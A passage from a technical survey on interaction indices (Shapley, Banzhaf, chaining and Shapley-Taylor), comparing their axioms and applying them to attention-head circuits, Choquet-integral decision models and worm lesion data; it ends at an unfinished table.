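Symmetry is more debatable because it prevents an index from giving different weights to two contexts of the same size. An analyst studying A and B may care mostly about contexts in which C is intact, because without C there is no name to copy. Marichal and Mathonet's weighted Banzhaf index allows such preferences by giving each component its own probability of staying intact. They prove that this index is symmetric only if all these probabilities are equal.

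### The recursive axiom

To fix the remaining constants, Grabisch and Roubens added a rule that derives the score of a group from the scores of smaller groups. For a pair, it compares i's score when j is always intact with i's score when j is always ablated:

$$I(v,\{i,j\}) = I(v_{+j},\{i\}) - I(v_{-j},\{i\})$$

Both games on the right leave out j as a player. The game v₋ⱼ has the values v(T), with j ablated throughout, and v₊ⱼ has the values v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j}), with j intact throughout. For a larger group S, the same rule holds with S replacing the pair and S without j replacing i. The result must be the same whichever member of S is chosen as j.

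In the three-head circuit, head A has a Shapley value of 0 if B is always intact, because B already copies the name. If B is always ablated, A and C form an AND gate worth 6, and A's Shapley value is 3. The SII of A and B is the difference between these two values, 0 − 3 = −3.

Likewise, in general, the Shapley value of i in each smaller game is a weighted average of the gains from restoring i. Subtracting one average from the other gives a weighted average of the differences between the two gains in each context, and each difference is a discrete derivative. The weights are those of the Shapley value in a circuit of n − 1 components, which match those in the SII formula for pairs.

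Grabisch and Roubens proved that SII is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, the recursive axiom and efficiency for single components. If 2-efficiency, a condition on merging two components, replaces efficiency, the only solution is BII. Efficiency here applies only to the scores of single components, which already sum to the whole effect, so adding the scores of pairs generally makes the total too large or too small.

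The pair score that Keinan and colleagues used for lesion experiments in 2004 is SII in another form. Subtracting the two separate Shapley values from the merged pair's value cancels the Möbius coefficients of groups that contain only one of the two elements. Each group R that contains both contributes m(R)/(|R| − 1), as it does in SII.

Kaufman and colleagues applied this score to experiments on the worm *C. elegans*, in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and measured how well the worm moved towards an attractant. The data covered 31 combinations of eight neuron pairs, and a statistical model predicted performance for the rest of the 256 possible combinations. The ASE pair contributed most for all four attractants, while the ASH pair made performance worse on average.

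For three of the four attractants, the interaction between ASE and ASH was negative, so ASE contributed less when ASH was intact. Kaufman and colleagues interpreted this as mutual suppression, which fits other evidence that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. A negative score therefore need not mean that one element backs up the other.

Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than the Shapley axioms. Symmetry and efficiency are properties that scores should have, whereas the recursive axiom is a procedure for calculating a larger group's score from those of smaller groups, so it produces a unique answer almost by construction. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006) made a similar criticism in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, calling the axiom "tailor-made". They also pointed out that once the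 scores of single components are known, the recursion determines all the others. Linearity, dummy and symmetry are then not needed to determine the scores of larger groups.

This criticism is right about the form of the axiom, but circuit analysts already make the comparison itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues needed group ablations to find the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. Comparing a head's contribution with and without another head is a natural way to look for a backup.

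The weighting is harder to justify. The recursive axiom requires a pair's contexts to have the same weights as a single component's contexts in a circuit with one fewer component, and the usual practice of ablation gives no reason for this requirement.

The recursion also assumes that the analyst can keep or ablate every component independently. This assumption fails if one component contains another, as a layer contains its neurons. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) extends the notion of interaction to games in which some coalitions cannot form.

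### Merging two components

The condition that leads to BII concerns what happens when the analyst treats two components as one. Let v₍ᵢⱼ₎ be the game in which i and j form a single unit [ij], so that both are intact or both are ablated. An index satisfies 2-efficiency if

$$I(v,\{i\}) + I(v,\{j\}) = I(v_{[ij]},\{[ij]\})$$

The generalised version, as Tsai and colleagues state it, applies the same condition to the interactions of i and j with any group S of other components:

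$$I(v, S \cup \{i\}) + I(v, S \cup \{j\}) = I(v_{[ij]}, S \cup \{[ij]\})$$

BII satisfies both conditions and SII satisfies neither. Suppose four heads in series produce an effect of 1 only if all four are intact. Every pair then has a BII of 1/4. If the analyst merges two of the heads, the merged unit has a BII of 1/2 with each remaining head, which equals the sum of the two merged heads' original BIIs with that head. Under SII, each pair scores 1/3 before the merger, so the corresponding sum is 2/3, but the merged unit scores only 1/2 with each remaining head.

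The choice of units is partly arbitrary, since one analyst may treat two similar heads as separate components while another treats them as one. 2-efficiency is therefore an argument for BII, but a limited one, because it protects only the sum for the two merged components. Other components' values can still change. When A and B in the three-head circuit become a single unit, C's Banzhaf value falls from 4.5 to 3.

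For the same reason, the property does not extend to larger mergers, so BII scores are not preserved under every regrouping. Three heads in series with a joint effect of 1 have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, which sum to 3/4, but the unit formed from all three has a value of 1.

### Partnerships in place of recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues obtained both indices without the recursive axiom. Their main tool is the partnership, a group whose members have no effect unless all of them are intact. Formally, P is a partnership if v(L ∪ T) = v(T) for every proper subset L of P and every coalition T of components outside P. Heads in series form a partnership if none of them affects the behaviour in any other way.

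The first stage uses five axioms, with v(∅) set to zero:

- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores.
- Monotonicity: if restoring a component never lowers v, no single component has a negative score.
- k-monotonicity, for every k of at least 2: if the discrete derivatives of all groups of 2 to k components are non-negative in every context, no such group has a negative score.
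- Dummy partnership: if a partnership P adds the same amount v(P) to every coalition of other components, its score is v(P), and any group made up of P and further components scores zero.
- Symmetry: relabelling the components relabels the scores and changes nothing else.

An index satisfies the first four axioms if and only if it is a weighted average of discrete derivatives, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues call such an index a probabilistic interaction index. If it also satisfies symmetry, the weights depend only on the sizes of the sets involved, and the index is called cardinal-probabilistic.

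The k-monotonicity axiom rules out negative weights. The dummy partnership axiom makes the weights sum to 1, because it requires S to have a score of 1 in the unanimity game on S, where the discrete derivative of S is 1 in every context.

A circuit analyst would probably insist most on the k-monotonicity axiom, because it would be absurd for an index to indicate redundancy when no pair is redundant in any context. This axiom also excludes the rule that gave the redundant heads A and B a score of +2. The dummy partnership axiom is closer to a choice of units. It ensures that an AND gate worth 6, with no connection to anything else, has an interaction of 6 rather than some multiple of 6.

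To choose one index from this family, Fujimoto and colleagues add a condition on partnerships that do interact with other components. Reduced-partnership consistency requires the interaction score of a partnership to equal the score of the same partnership merged into one unit:

$$I(v,P) = I(v_{[P]},\{[P]\})$$

Together with the five axioms and efficiency for single components, this condition gives SII. With 2-efficiency in place of efficiency, it gives BII.

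An alternative condition, partnership allocation, requires the score of a partnership to be a fixed multiple of the score of any one member, where the multiple depends only on the size of the partnership:

$$I(v,P) = \alpha_{|P|}\, I(v,\{i\}) \quad \text{for every } i \in P$$

Combined with 2-efficiency, this again gives BII. Combined with efficiency, however, it gives a different index, the chaining interaction index of Marichal and Roubens (1999), in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*:

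$$I_{\text{ch}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|S|\,(n-|S|-|T|)!\,(|S|+|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

The chaining index also extends the Shapley value, but it differs from SII in how the members of S return when components are restored in random order. For the chaining index, components return one at a time, and the context of S is all the other components already restored when the last member of S returns. For SII, the whole group returns together, as if it were one component. Waiting for the last member gives more weight to contexts with more components intact. In the three-head circuit, the later of A and B returns after C in four of the six orders, so the chaining index gives them −6 × 4/6 = −4.

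Suppose heads G and H work in series and head K can replace both. The margin is 6 if G and H are both intact or if K is intact, and 0 otherwise. G and H form a partnership because neither affects the margin without the other. Merged into one unit, they form an OR gate with K, and the unit has a Shapley value of 3. By the partnership condition, SII therefore gives the pair G and H a score of 3.

G and H each have a Shapley value of 1. Partnership allocation doubles this for a pair, so the chaining index gives 2. If the route had five heads in series instead of two, the SII of the five would still be 3, but their chaining index would fall to 1. An analyst comparing two routes would not usually want a score to fall just because one route passes through more heads, and reduced-partnership consistency prevents this.

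It also explains the weighting in the recursive axiom. A group of s components in a circuit of n has n − s others around it, the same number as a single merged unit has in the reduced circuit. A cardinal-probabilistic index satisfies reduced-partnership consistency if and only if it gives each subset of these other components the same weight for the group as for the merged unit.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, given linearity, dummy partnership and symmetry, this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom. The objection of Tsai and colleagues therefore applies to one way of stating the requirement, not to the requirement itself. Their other complaints still apply, because both conditions lead to the same indices. For example, the indices violate efficiency once an explanation includes interactions, and their scores do not depend on the maximum order an explanation reports. This independence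 can also be useful, since a pair's score stays the same when an analyst reports triples as well.

Exact partnerships are probably rare in trained networks. For example, in the Mary-and-John circuit, negative name mover L10H7 keeps about half its effect when S-Inhibition head L8H6 is ablated. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured ten heads from five groups in the same circuit and found mostly redundancy between heads with the same role, and mostly synergy in a pair where one head builds on another's output.

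The partnership axioms still affect the scores of all these heads. Every non-empty subset of R is a partnership in the unanimity game on R, and linearity extends the scores for unanimity games to every other value function. An analyst who accepts the condition for ideal chains therefore also accepts a score for redundant heads.

### Choosing the contexts directly

Fujimoto and colleagues also characterise two indices that do not average over contexts. The internal interaction axiom requires the score of S to depend only on coalitions within S. Together with the same five axioms, it determines a unique index, the Möbius coefficient, which is the discrete derivative with everything outside S ablated. The external interaction axiom requires the score to depend only on coalitions in which everything outside S is intact. It yields the discrete derivative with everything outside S intact, which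 they call the external interaction index. For a pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same quantity with the opposite sign.

All five indices average the curve D_S(p), each with different weights on p. In the table, s is the size of the group S, and d is the number of components outside S in a larger group R whose Möbius coefficient contributes to the score.

| Index | Probability p that each other component is intact | Weight on m(R) | Axioms added to the first five | A and B | A and C |
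|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 1 if d = 0, otherwise 0 | internal interaction | 0 | 6 |
| BII | 1/2 | 1/2^d | 2-efficiency and either partnership condition | −3 | 3 |
| SII | all values equally | 1/(d + 1) | efficiency, reduced-partnership consistency | −3 | 3 |
| Chaining | all values, with density s·p^(s−1) | s/(s + d) | efficiency, partnership allocation | −4 | 2 |
| External | 1 | 1 | external interaction | −6 | 0 |

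Marichal and Mathonet interpret the averages by supposing that players join a coalition independently, with unknown probabilities. The expected interaction is SII if all players share one probability, with every value equally likely, and BII if each player has a separate one.

This reasoning suits voters or business partners, who may or may not take part, but it fits a neural network poorly because every component is present in normal use, so p is 1. An analyst who wants to know how two heads interact in the working model has a better reason to adopt the external interaction axiom than to adopt efficiency or 2-efficiency.

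The external index has a serious weakness too, because it gives A and C a score of 0 even though A cannot copy a name unless C has selected it. SII and BII both give this pair +3, because half their weight falls on the context in which B is ablated. Averaging over damaged networks can therefore detect a dependence that a backup masks in the intact network. Marichal and Mathonet conclude that no single index suits every practical situation. For A and C, the choice of index depends on whether the claim is about what the intact model would lose or about which heads rely on each other's output.

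## Interaction between criteria in multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis studies how to choose between options that differ on several criteria, such as the price, safety and comfort of a car. Interaction indices were first used in practice in this field, and the usual interpretation of their signs comes from it. In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens wrote that they knew of no notion of interaction in game theory, although Owen had defined one, the "co-value", in 1972.

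The simplest way to score an option is to take a weighted average of its scores on the criteria. Mayag and Bouyssou (2019), in *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model*, use a classic example to show how this can fail. A dean compares four students, whose marks are out of 20:

| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
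| 2 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The dean prefers student 2 to student 1, because languages matter more than statistics for someone who is good at mathematics. But the dean prefers student 3 to student 4, because statistics matters more for someone who is weak at mathematics. In each pair, one student has two more marks in statistics and the other has two more in languages. The first preference requires a larger weight for languages and the second requires a larger weight for statistics, so no weighted average fits both.

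### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity μ gives a weight to every subset of the set N of criteria, not only to single criteria. It satisfies μ(∅) = 0 and μ(N) = 1 and is monotone, so adding a criterion to a set never lowers the set's weight. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games*, interpret the weight of a set S as the overall score of an option that is perfectly satisfactory on the criteria in S and completely unacceptable on the rest. A capacity is therefore a value function in which satisfied criteria replace intact components.

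Most real options lie between these extremes. The Choquet integral extends the capacity to them. Let x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ be the option's scores in increasing order, with x₍₀₎ = 0. Then

$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(x_{(i)} - x_{(i-1)}\bigr)\,\mu(\{(i),\dots,(n)\})$$

The lowest score counts in full because the option reaches that level on every criterion. Each increase above that score counts in proportion to the weight of the criteria that reach the higher level.

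Mayag and Bouyssou found a capacity that fits the dean's preferences:

| Subjects | Weight |
|---|---|
| Languages | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 |
| Statistics | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 0.5 |
| Statistics and languages | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and languages | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

Student 1 has at least 7 marks in all three subjects, another 6 in both mathematics and statistics, and a final 3 in mathematics alone. The overall score is 7 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 11.5. Students 2, 3 and 4 score 12.5, 9.5 and 8.5, so student 2 ranks above student 1 and student 3 ranks above student 4.

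The Choquet integral can also be written with Möbius coefficients, as Grabisch and colleagues show:

$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{R \subseteq N} m(R)\,\min_{i \in R} x_i$$

Each unanimity game, which acts as an AND gate on whole components, becomes a minimum. For the three-head circuit, where A and B can each copy the name that C selects, the formula gives 6·min(x_C, max(x_A, x_B)). It has a minimum because the circuit needs C, and a maximum because either A or B is enough.

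### "Both needed" and "either will do"

The formula is simplest for a two-additive capacity, in which all Möbius coefficients above pairs are zero. If φᵢ is the Shapley value of criterion i and Iᵢⱼ is the Shapley interaction index (SII) of i and j, then

$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_i \varphi_i x_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\{i,j\}} I_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

The first sum is a weighted average. The second corrects it for differences between the scores, so a positive interaction penalises an unbalanced option and a negative one rewards it.

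With two equally important criteria, each φ is 1/2 and the overall score is ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½I|x₁ − x₂|. This equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ when I = 1 and the larger when I = −1. An option that scores 16 and 8 on the two criteria gets 8 when I = 1, 12 when I = 0 and 16 when I = −1. Grabisch and Roubens call the behaviour at I = 1 conjunctive, because the option must do well on both criteria, and the behaviour at I = −1 disjunctive, because doing well on one is enough.

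Under the dean's capacity, the interaction is −0.5 for mathematics and statistics, +0.5 for mathematics and languages, and 0 for statistics and languages. These values match the stated reasons. The first is negative because someone good at mathematics gains little from also being good at statistics.

Grabisch and Roubens also call a criterion a veto if the overall score can never exceed the score on that criterion, and a "favor" if the overall score can never fall below it. A veto has a non-negative interaction with every other criterion and a favor has a non-positive one, but a criterion with either pattern of signs is not necessarily a veto or a favor. Head C is a veto in the three-head circuit, and its SII with each of the other heads is +3.

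Owen's multilinear extension also scores options between the extremes, but it uses a product where the Choquet integral uses a minimum. Suppose the analyst switches two criteria between fully satisfied and unsatisfied, draws the scores on all the others at random between 0 and 1, and averages the resulting interaction. Grabisch and colleagues prove that this average is SII for the Choquet integral and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) for the multilinear extension. Ridaoui and colleagues conclude that the scoring model should determine the index. They add that efficiency, the usual argument for Shapley values, makes no sense for criteria because there is no payoff to share.

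### Restricting a model and shortening a report

A capacity is k-additive if its Möbius coefficients are zero for every set of more than k criteria and at least one is non-zero for a set of exactly k. Grabisch introduced this restriction because the number of weights in a full capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With ten criteria, a full capacity has 1,022 free values, while a two-additive one has 54.

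The restriction also makes the indices agree. If the Möbius coefficients are zero for all sets of more than two criteria, a pair's discrete derivative is the same in every context, so any average over contexts gives the same score. SII, BII, the chaining index, the external index and the Möbius coefficient are therefore equal for every pair.

Reporting only single components and pairs from a network is a different matter, because the larger interactions remain in the network. The three-head circuit has a triple coefficient of −6. Its Shapley values are 1, 1 and 4, and its SII scores are −3 for A with B and +3 for each of them with C. Putting these numbers into the two-additive formula gives the right value for the full circuit, 6, but the wrong value for every partly ablated state:

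| Heads left intact | Two-additive formula | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | −1 | 0 |
| C with A or B | 5 | 6 |

A decision analyst who adopts a two-additive capacity assumes that someone's preferences involve no interactions among three or more criteria, and can test whether any such capacity fits those preferences. A circuit analyst who leaves out the scores for triples of components has not assumed that those interactions are zero, but readers assume this if they treat the pair scores as a complete model.

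### Whether preferences determine the sign

The dean stated preferences rather than weights, and many capacities fit those preferences. Mayag and Bouyssou list nine, across which the interaction between mathematics and statistics ranges from −0.75 to +0.1. The other two interactions also change sign. Mayag and Bouyssou conclude that the preferences show only that at least one of the three interactions is nonzero.

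In the two-additive model, the preferences imply that the mathematics–languages interaction is larger than the mathematics–statistics interaction, but they do not determine the sign of either. Student 2's lead over student 1 plus student 3's lead over student 4 equals twice the difference between the first interaction and the second. Both leads are positive, so this difference is positive too.

Mayag and Bouyssou call an interaction necessarily negative if it is negative in every capacity that fits the preferences, and possibly negative if it is negative in at least one. To test whether an interaction is necessarily negative, they use linear programming to search for a capacity that fits all the preferences and gives the chosen pair a non-negative interaction. If none exists, the interaction is necessarily negative. For mathematics and statistics, this search finds a capacity with an interaction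 of 0, and the reverse search, for a non-positive interaction, finds one with −0.5. The interaction is therefore neither necessarily negative nor necessarily positive.

People's rankings of options may not determine whether two criteria interact positively or negatively, especially when they compare only options that are satisfactory or neutral on each criterion. Suppose someone ranks four options from best to worst: both criteria satisfied, only the first, only the second, and neither. Weights of 0.9 and 0.8 for the single criteria fit this ranking and give an interaction of 1 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.7, but weights of 0.2 and 0.1 also fit it and give +0.7.

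*On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria* (Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou, 2022) proves a version for capacities of any order. If the preferences contain no ties and some capacity fits them, then at least one capacity that fits them gives a positive SII to every group of two or more criteria. The proof constructs such a capacity by sorting the sets of criteria into ranks and making the weights grow so steeply from one rank to the next that the full set outweighs all the negative terms.

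Ties between options can determine the sign of an interaction. For the two-additive model, with options that are satisfactory on at most two criteria, Mayag and Bouyssou prove that a pair's interaction is necessarily negative if and only if the preferences imply that one criterion adds nothing when the other is satisfied but is worth something by itself. This is exact redundancy, like that of heads A and B when C is intact. They have no matching result for positive interactions.

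The sign can mislead in practice. Mayag fitted a capacity to an expert's preferences about French hospitals for weight-loss surgery, and reported that the number of operations and the hospital's reputation were complementary (+0.7), while the number of operations and the average length of stay were redundant (−0.1). Mayag and Bouyssou later withdrew this interpretation because other capacities fit the same five preferences. A weighted average also fits them, with a weight of 0.8 on the number of operations, 0.2 on the use of modern techniques and 0 on the other two criteria, so the preferences give no evidence of any interaction.

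Comparisons with intermediate options are more informative. If someone prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), each criterion alone must have a weight above 0.5, so their interaction must be negative. If they prefer (0.5, 0.5) to both, the interaction must be positive. Timonin has shown that the capacity can be unique when preferences cover a whole continuum of options.

### What carries over to networks

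Unlike the dean's adviser, a circuit analyst can run the network to get v(S) as a number. For a fixed output measure, the exact values for all coalitions determine the sign of every interaction index. If only the order of the coalitions is meaningful, the sign can again be ambiguous, because a nonlinear rescaling of the output can change it while preserving that order.

Monotonicity is the main obstacle to interpreting the signs of interactions in neural networks as they are interpreted in multi-criteria decision analysis. Satisfying a criterion never makes an option worse, but restoring a component can make the measured behaviour worse. Monotonicity also means that, in a two-additive capacity, half the sum of a criterion's absolute interactions cannot exceed its Shapley value, a limit that does not apply to networks.

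Without monotonicity, a negative interaction score does not necessarily mean that either component is enough on its own. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative name movers have negative interactions with heads they depend on. An analyst should therefore check the sign of each component's own effect in several contexts before interpreting a negative interaction as redundancy.

Analysts choose the criteria, and Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues note that there are rarely more than 12. Criteria also differ from components in how they affect each other. An option's score on one criterion is a fixed input to the model, so changing another score does not affect it. But ablating an early head can change what a later head computes. Some interactions in a circuit arise this way, while those in a Choquet model come only from how the model combines the scores.

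The Choquet integral also requires commensurate scales, because it sorts an option's scores and subtracts one from another. In the hospital study, for example, 500 operations a year and an average stay of zero days both counted as fully satisfactory. Mayag and Bouyssou say that researchers disagree about what commensurability means and how to test it. For neural networks, the problem arises only with partial ablation, because half the activation of one head doesn't equal half the activation of another in any obvious sense. If every component is either intact or ablated, the formula uses only the values 0 and 1.

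### Several levels of ablation

Multichoice games avoid this difficulty because they do not compare levels between players. Each player has a level from 0 to k, and the value function assigns a number to every combination of levels. For a network, level 0 could mean that a component is ablated, level k that it is intact, and intermediate levels that its activation is between its ablated and intact values.

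Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interaction indices for multichoice games*, extend SII to these games. Let y be the levels of the components outside a group S of size s, with q of them above level 0 and r of them at level k. The signed interaction index is

$$I(S) = \sum_{y} \frac{(n-s-q)!\,r!}{(n-s-q+r+1)!} \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-|L|}\, v(k_L, 0_{S \setminus L}, y)$$

Here the members of L are at level k and the other members of S are at level 0. With k = 1, this is the ordinary SII. The axioms resemble those for SII, with one important addition, invariance, which requires the score to stay the same if the effect of each step between levels moves up one level, with the effect of the top step moving to the bottom.

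Invariance has a cost, because it removes the intermediate levels of the group itself from the formula. Ridaoui and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who judges a system's latency and quality on a scale from 0 to 2:

| | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latency 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latency 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Between levels 0 and 1, the engineer requires both criteria to rise, and the discrete derivative is +1. Between levels 1 and 2, raising either criterion is enough, and the derivative is −1. It is 0 in the other two squares of the grid. The signed index uses only the values at the grid's four corners, giving 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. This equals the sum of the derivatives over the four squares, where the +1 and −1 cancel. Ordinary ablation also compares only the extremes, so it would miss this interaction too. A neuron whose response first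 rises steeply and then saturates could produce the same pattern.

To prevent such cancellation, Ridaoui and colleagues also define an absolute interaction index, which adds up the absolute values of the local derivatives. It gives the engineer's criteria a score of 2. This index cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy, and it is not linear, so the average of the scores over prompts no longer equals the score of the average. Measurement noise would also raise it, since errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. For a single pair of components, a table of the signed local derivatives avoids most of these problems and needs only nine settings per context at three levels, compared with four for ordinary ablation. The number of contexts grows much faster, from about 17 million to 282 billion for a pair in a circuit of 26 heads.

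## The Shapley-Taylor index and interactions that sum to the total effect

The statement "this pair of heads accounts for 30% of the behaviour" treats an interaction score as a share of a total. Kaufman and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they credited two yeast genes with 0.26 of normal DNA repair. Such a share only makes sense if all the reported scores add up to the whole. For an explanation with maximum order ℓ, efficiency therefore requires

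$$\sum_{1 \le |S| \le \ell} I(S) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

The Shapley interaction index (SII) cannot meet this condition in general, because its single-component scores already sum to the total effect. In the three-head circuit, where A and B can each copy the name that C selects, the single-component scores sum to 6, which is the whole effect, and the pair scores add another 3.

### SII totals in larger circuits

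Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess can grow without limit. Suppose n components in series produce an effect of 1 only if all of them are intact. Each pair has an SII of 1/(n − 1), and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the pair scores sum to n/2. For 26 heads in series, the pair scores alone would sum to 13 times the total effect.

Their other example is a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least half the components are intact and 0 otherwise. With three or more components, every pair has an SII of 0, but some larger groups have nonzero scores. The sum of the scores over groups of all sizes diverges and changes sign as the number of components, n, grows. For three to seven components, the sums are −1, 2, 7, −8 and −33, although the output never exceeds 1. The paper also states that, for any given n, all groups of two or more have scores of the same sign. This is false for four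 components, where each triple scores −0.5 and the full group scores +3.

These examples are a reason not to read SII scores as shares of the total effect, but they aren't a problem for SII as an average of discrete derivatives, because such averages don't have to sum to any particular value.

### Defining the Shapley-Taylor index

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) depends on the maximum order ℓ that the analyst chooses:

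$$I_{\text{STII}}(S) = \begin{cases} \Delta_S v(\emptyset) = m(S) & \text{if } |S| < \ell \\[6pt] \dfrac{\ell}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \dfrac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\, \Delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S| = \ell \end{cases}$$

For sets smaller than the maximum order ℓ, the score is the discrete derivative with everything else ablated, which is the Möbius coefficient. For sets of size ℓ, the score is a weighted average of the discrete derivative over contexts. When ℓ = 1, only the second case applies, and the index is the Shapley value.

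The weights come from restoring the components one at a time in random order. The context of a group S of size ℓ is the set of components restored before the first member of S. For this context to be T, the first |T| components restored must be exactly those in T, which has probability 1 divided by the number of sets of size |T|. The next component must then belong to S, which has probability ℓ/(n − |T|). The weight in the formula is the product of these two probabilities.

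The chaining index instead measures the interaction when the last member of the group is restored, and SII restores the whole group at once. STII therefore puts more weight on heavily ablated contexts than either of them does. For a pair in a circuit of 26 heads, STII gives 7.7% of the weight to the context with all 24 other heads ablated and 0.3% to the one with all 24 intact. SII gives each 4%.

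In the three-head circuit with ℓ = 2, each single head scores 0 because no head has any effect alone. The pair A and B has a derivative of −6 if C returns before both of them and 0 otherwise. C returns first in two of the six orders, so the pair scores −6 × 2/6 = −2. The pair A and C has a derivative of 6 unless B returns first, so it scores 6 × 4/6 = 4, and the pair B and C also scores 4. The scores sum to 6, as efficiency requires.

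As percentages, these scores are 67%, 67% and −33%. So even an efficient index doesn't guarantee shares in the ordinary sense. When scores have different signs, two pairs can each account for 67% of the behaviour.

### Sharing out the Möbius coefficients

The top-order scores have a simpler form. In the unanimity game on a set R with at least ℓ members, a group S of ℓ members of R has a derivative of 1 if the context contains the rest of R, and 0 otherwise. In any given order, S therefore scores 1 only if its members are the last ℓ members of R to return. Exactly one group is last in each order, and all groups of size ℓ within R are equally likely to be that group. Each one's average score is 1 divided by the number of such groups. By linearity,

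$$I_{\text{STII}}(S) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{m(R)}{\binom{|R|}{\ell}} \qquad \text{for } |S| = \ell$$

Each group up to the maximum order ℓ thus retains its own Möbius coefficient, and every larger group's coefficient is divided equally among its subsets of size ℓ. With ℓ = 2, a triple's coefficient is divided among its 3 pairs, and a 26-head group's coefficient among its 325 pairs. Efficiency follows because the shares of each coefficient add up to that coefficient.

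The scores also sum to the total effect within each order, before any averaging. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out, an analyst can therefore draw the orders from another distribution without losing efficiency. For a circuit, a natural choice would be to restore earlier layers first. C then always returns before A and B, so the scores become −6 for the pair A and B, and +6 for each pair that includes C. This gives up symmetry but shows the full size of the redundancy between A and B.

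### The interaction distribution axiom

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency do not determine how much of a large group's coefficient should go to single components and how much to pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues settle this with the interaction distribution axiom. For the game c·u_R, where c is any constant, the axiom requires a score of zero for every group S with fewer than ℓ members that is strictly contained in R. It is meant to keep interactions among many components out of the scores of small groups.

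The proof that only STII satisfies all five axioms takes one unanimity game u_R at a time:

1. Components outside R are dummies, so any group that contains one of them scores zero.
2. By the new axiom, groups strictly inside R with fewer than ℓ members also score zero.
3. If R has fewer than ℓ members, the only group left is R itself, and by efficiency it scores 1.
4. If R has ℓ or more members, the groups left are its subsets of size ℓ. By symmetry they have equal scores, and by efficiency these scores sum to 1.
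5. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines all other scores.

In the three-head circuit, the new axiom divides the triple's whole coefficient of −6 among the three pairs, so the pair A and B scores −2.

In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) split the axiom into two requirements. First, the coefficient of a group no larger than the maximum order stays with that group. They defend this by treating the baseline as the absence of a component and arguing that components with no effect when all others are absent don't interact "in and of themselves". Second, the coefficient of a larger group goes only to groups of the maximum size.

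One can accept the first requirement and reject the second. Recursive Shapley treats one component's Shapley value as a game and calculates the other components' shares of it. For pairs, it gives each component 1/r² and each pair 2/r² in the unanimity game on r components. This is efficient, but it breaks the first requirement, since two heads that work only together would each get a quarter of the credit alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by using the rule only for groups larger than the maximum order. In the three-head circuit, the repaired index gives the pair A and B a score of −1.33 and each single head −0.67.

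Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that their top-order scores are "reductive", because they mix interactions of size ℓ with larger ones. They argue that the Shapley value does the same with ℓ = 1, and that the problem shrinks as ℓ rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best. They suggest a method that favours the largest groups when searching for strong interactions of a particular size, and a recursive method when all sizes up to the maximum matter.

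### The Taylor series

A Taylor series expresses a function's value at one point through its derivatives at another. Let g(p) be the expected behaviour when each component stays intact with probability p, independently of the others. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N). Expanding around p = 0 gives

$$g(1) - g(0) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell-1} \frac{g^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-p)^{\ell-1}}{(\ell-1)!}\, g^{(\ell)}(p)\, dp$$

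The last term is the remainder, which makes the expansion exact. The j-th derivative of g, divided by j!, is the sum over all groups of size j of the average discrete derivative D_S(p). At p = 0 these are the Möbius coefficients, so the terms before the remainder are the lower-order STII scores. The remainder splits into one part for each group of size ℓ:

$$I_{\text{STII}}(S) = \int_0^1 \ell\,(1-p)^{\ell-1}\, D_S(p)\, dp$$

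For pairs, the weight 2(1 − p) falls linearly from 2 for the fully ablated network (p = 0) to 0 for the intact one (p = 1). For A and B, D_S(p) = −6p, so the weighted integral is −2.

In an ordinary Taylor approximation, the remainder is the error from stopping early. STII assigns this error to the groups of size ℓ. A more cautious report would list the Möbius coefficients up to order ℓ and show the rest as unattributed. For the three-head circuit, it would list +6 for each pair that includes C, 0 for the pair of A and B, and −6 as unattributed.

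### Experiments with STII

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on three models, using input features as the players rather than internal components. The first was a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of movie reviews. They ablated a word by setting its embedding (the vector that represents it) to zero. They then looked for word pairs with large interactions in 100 test sentences.

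| Interaction | Example | Score as a fraction of the total change |
|---|---|---|
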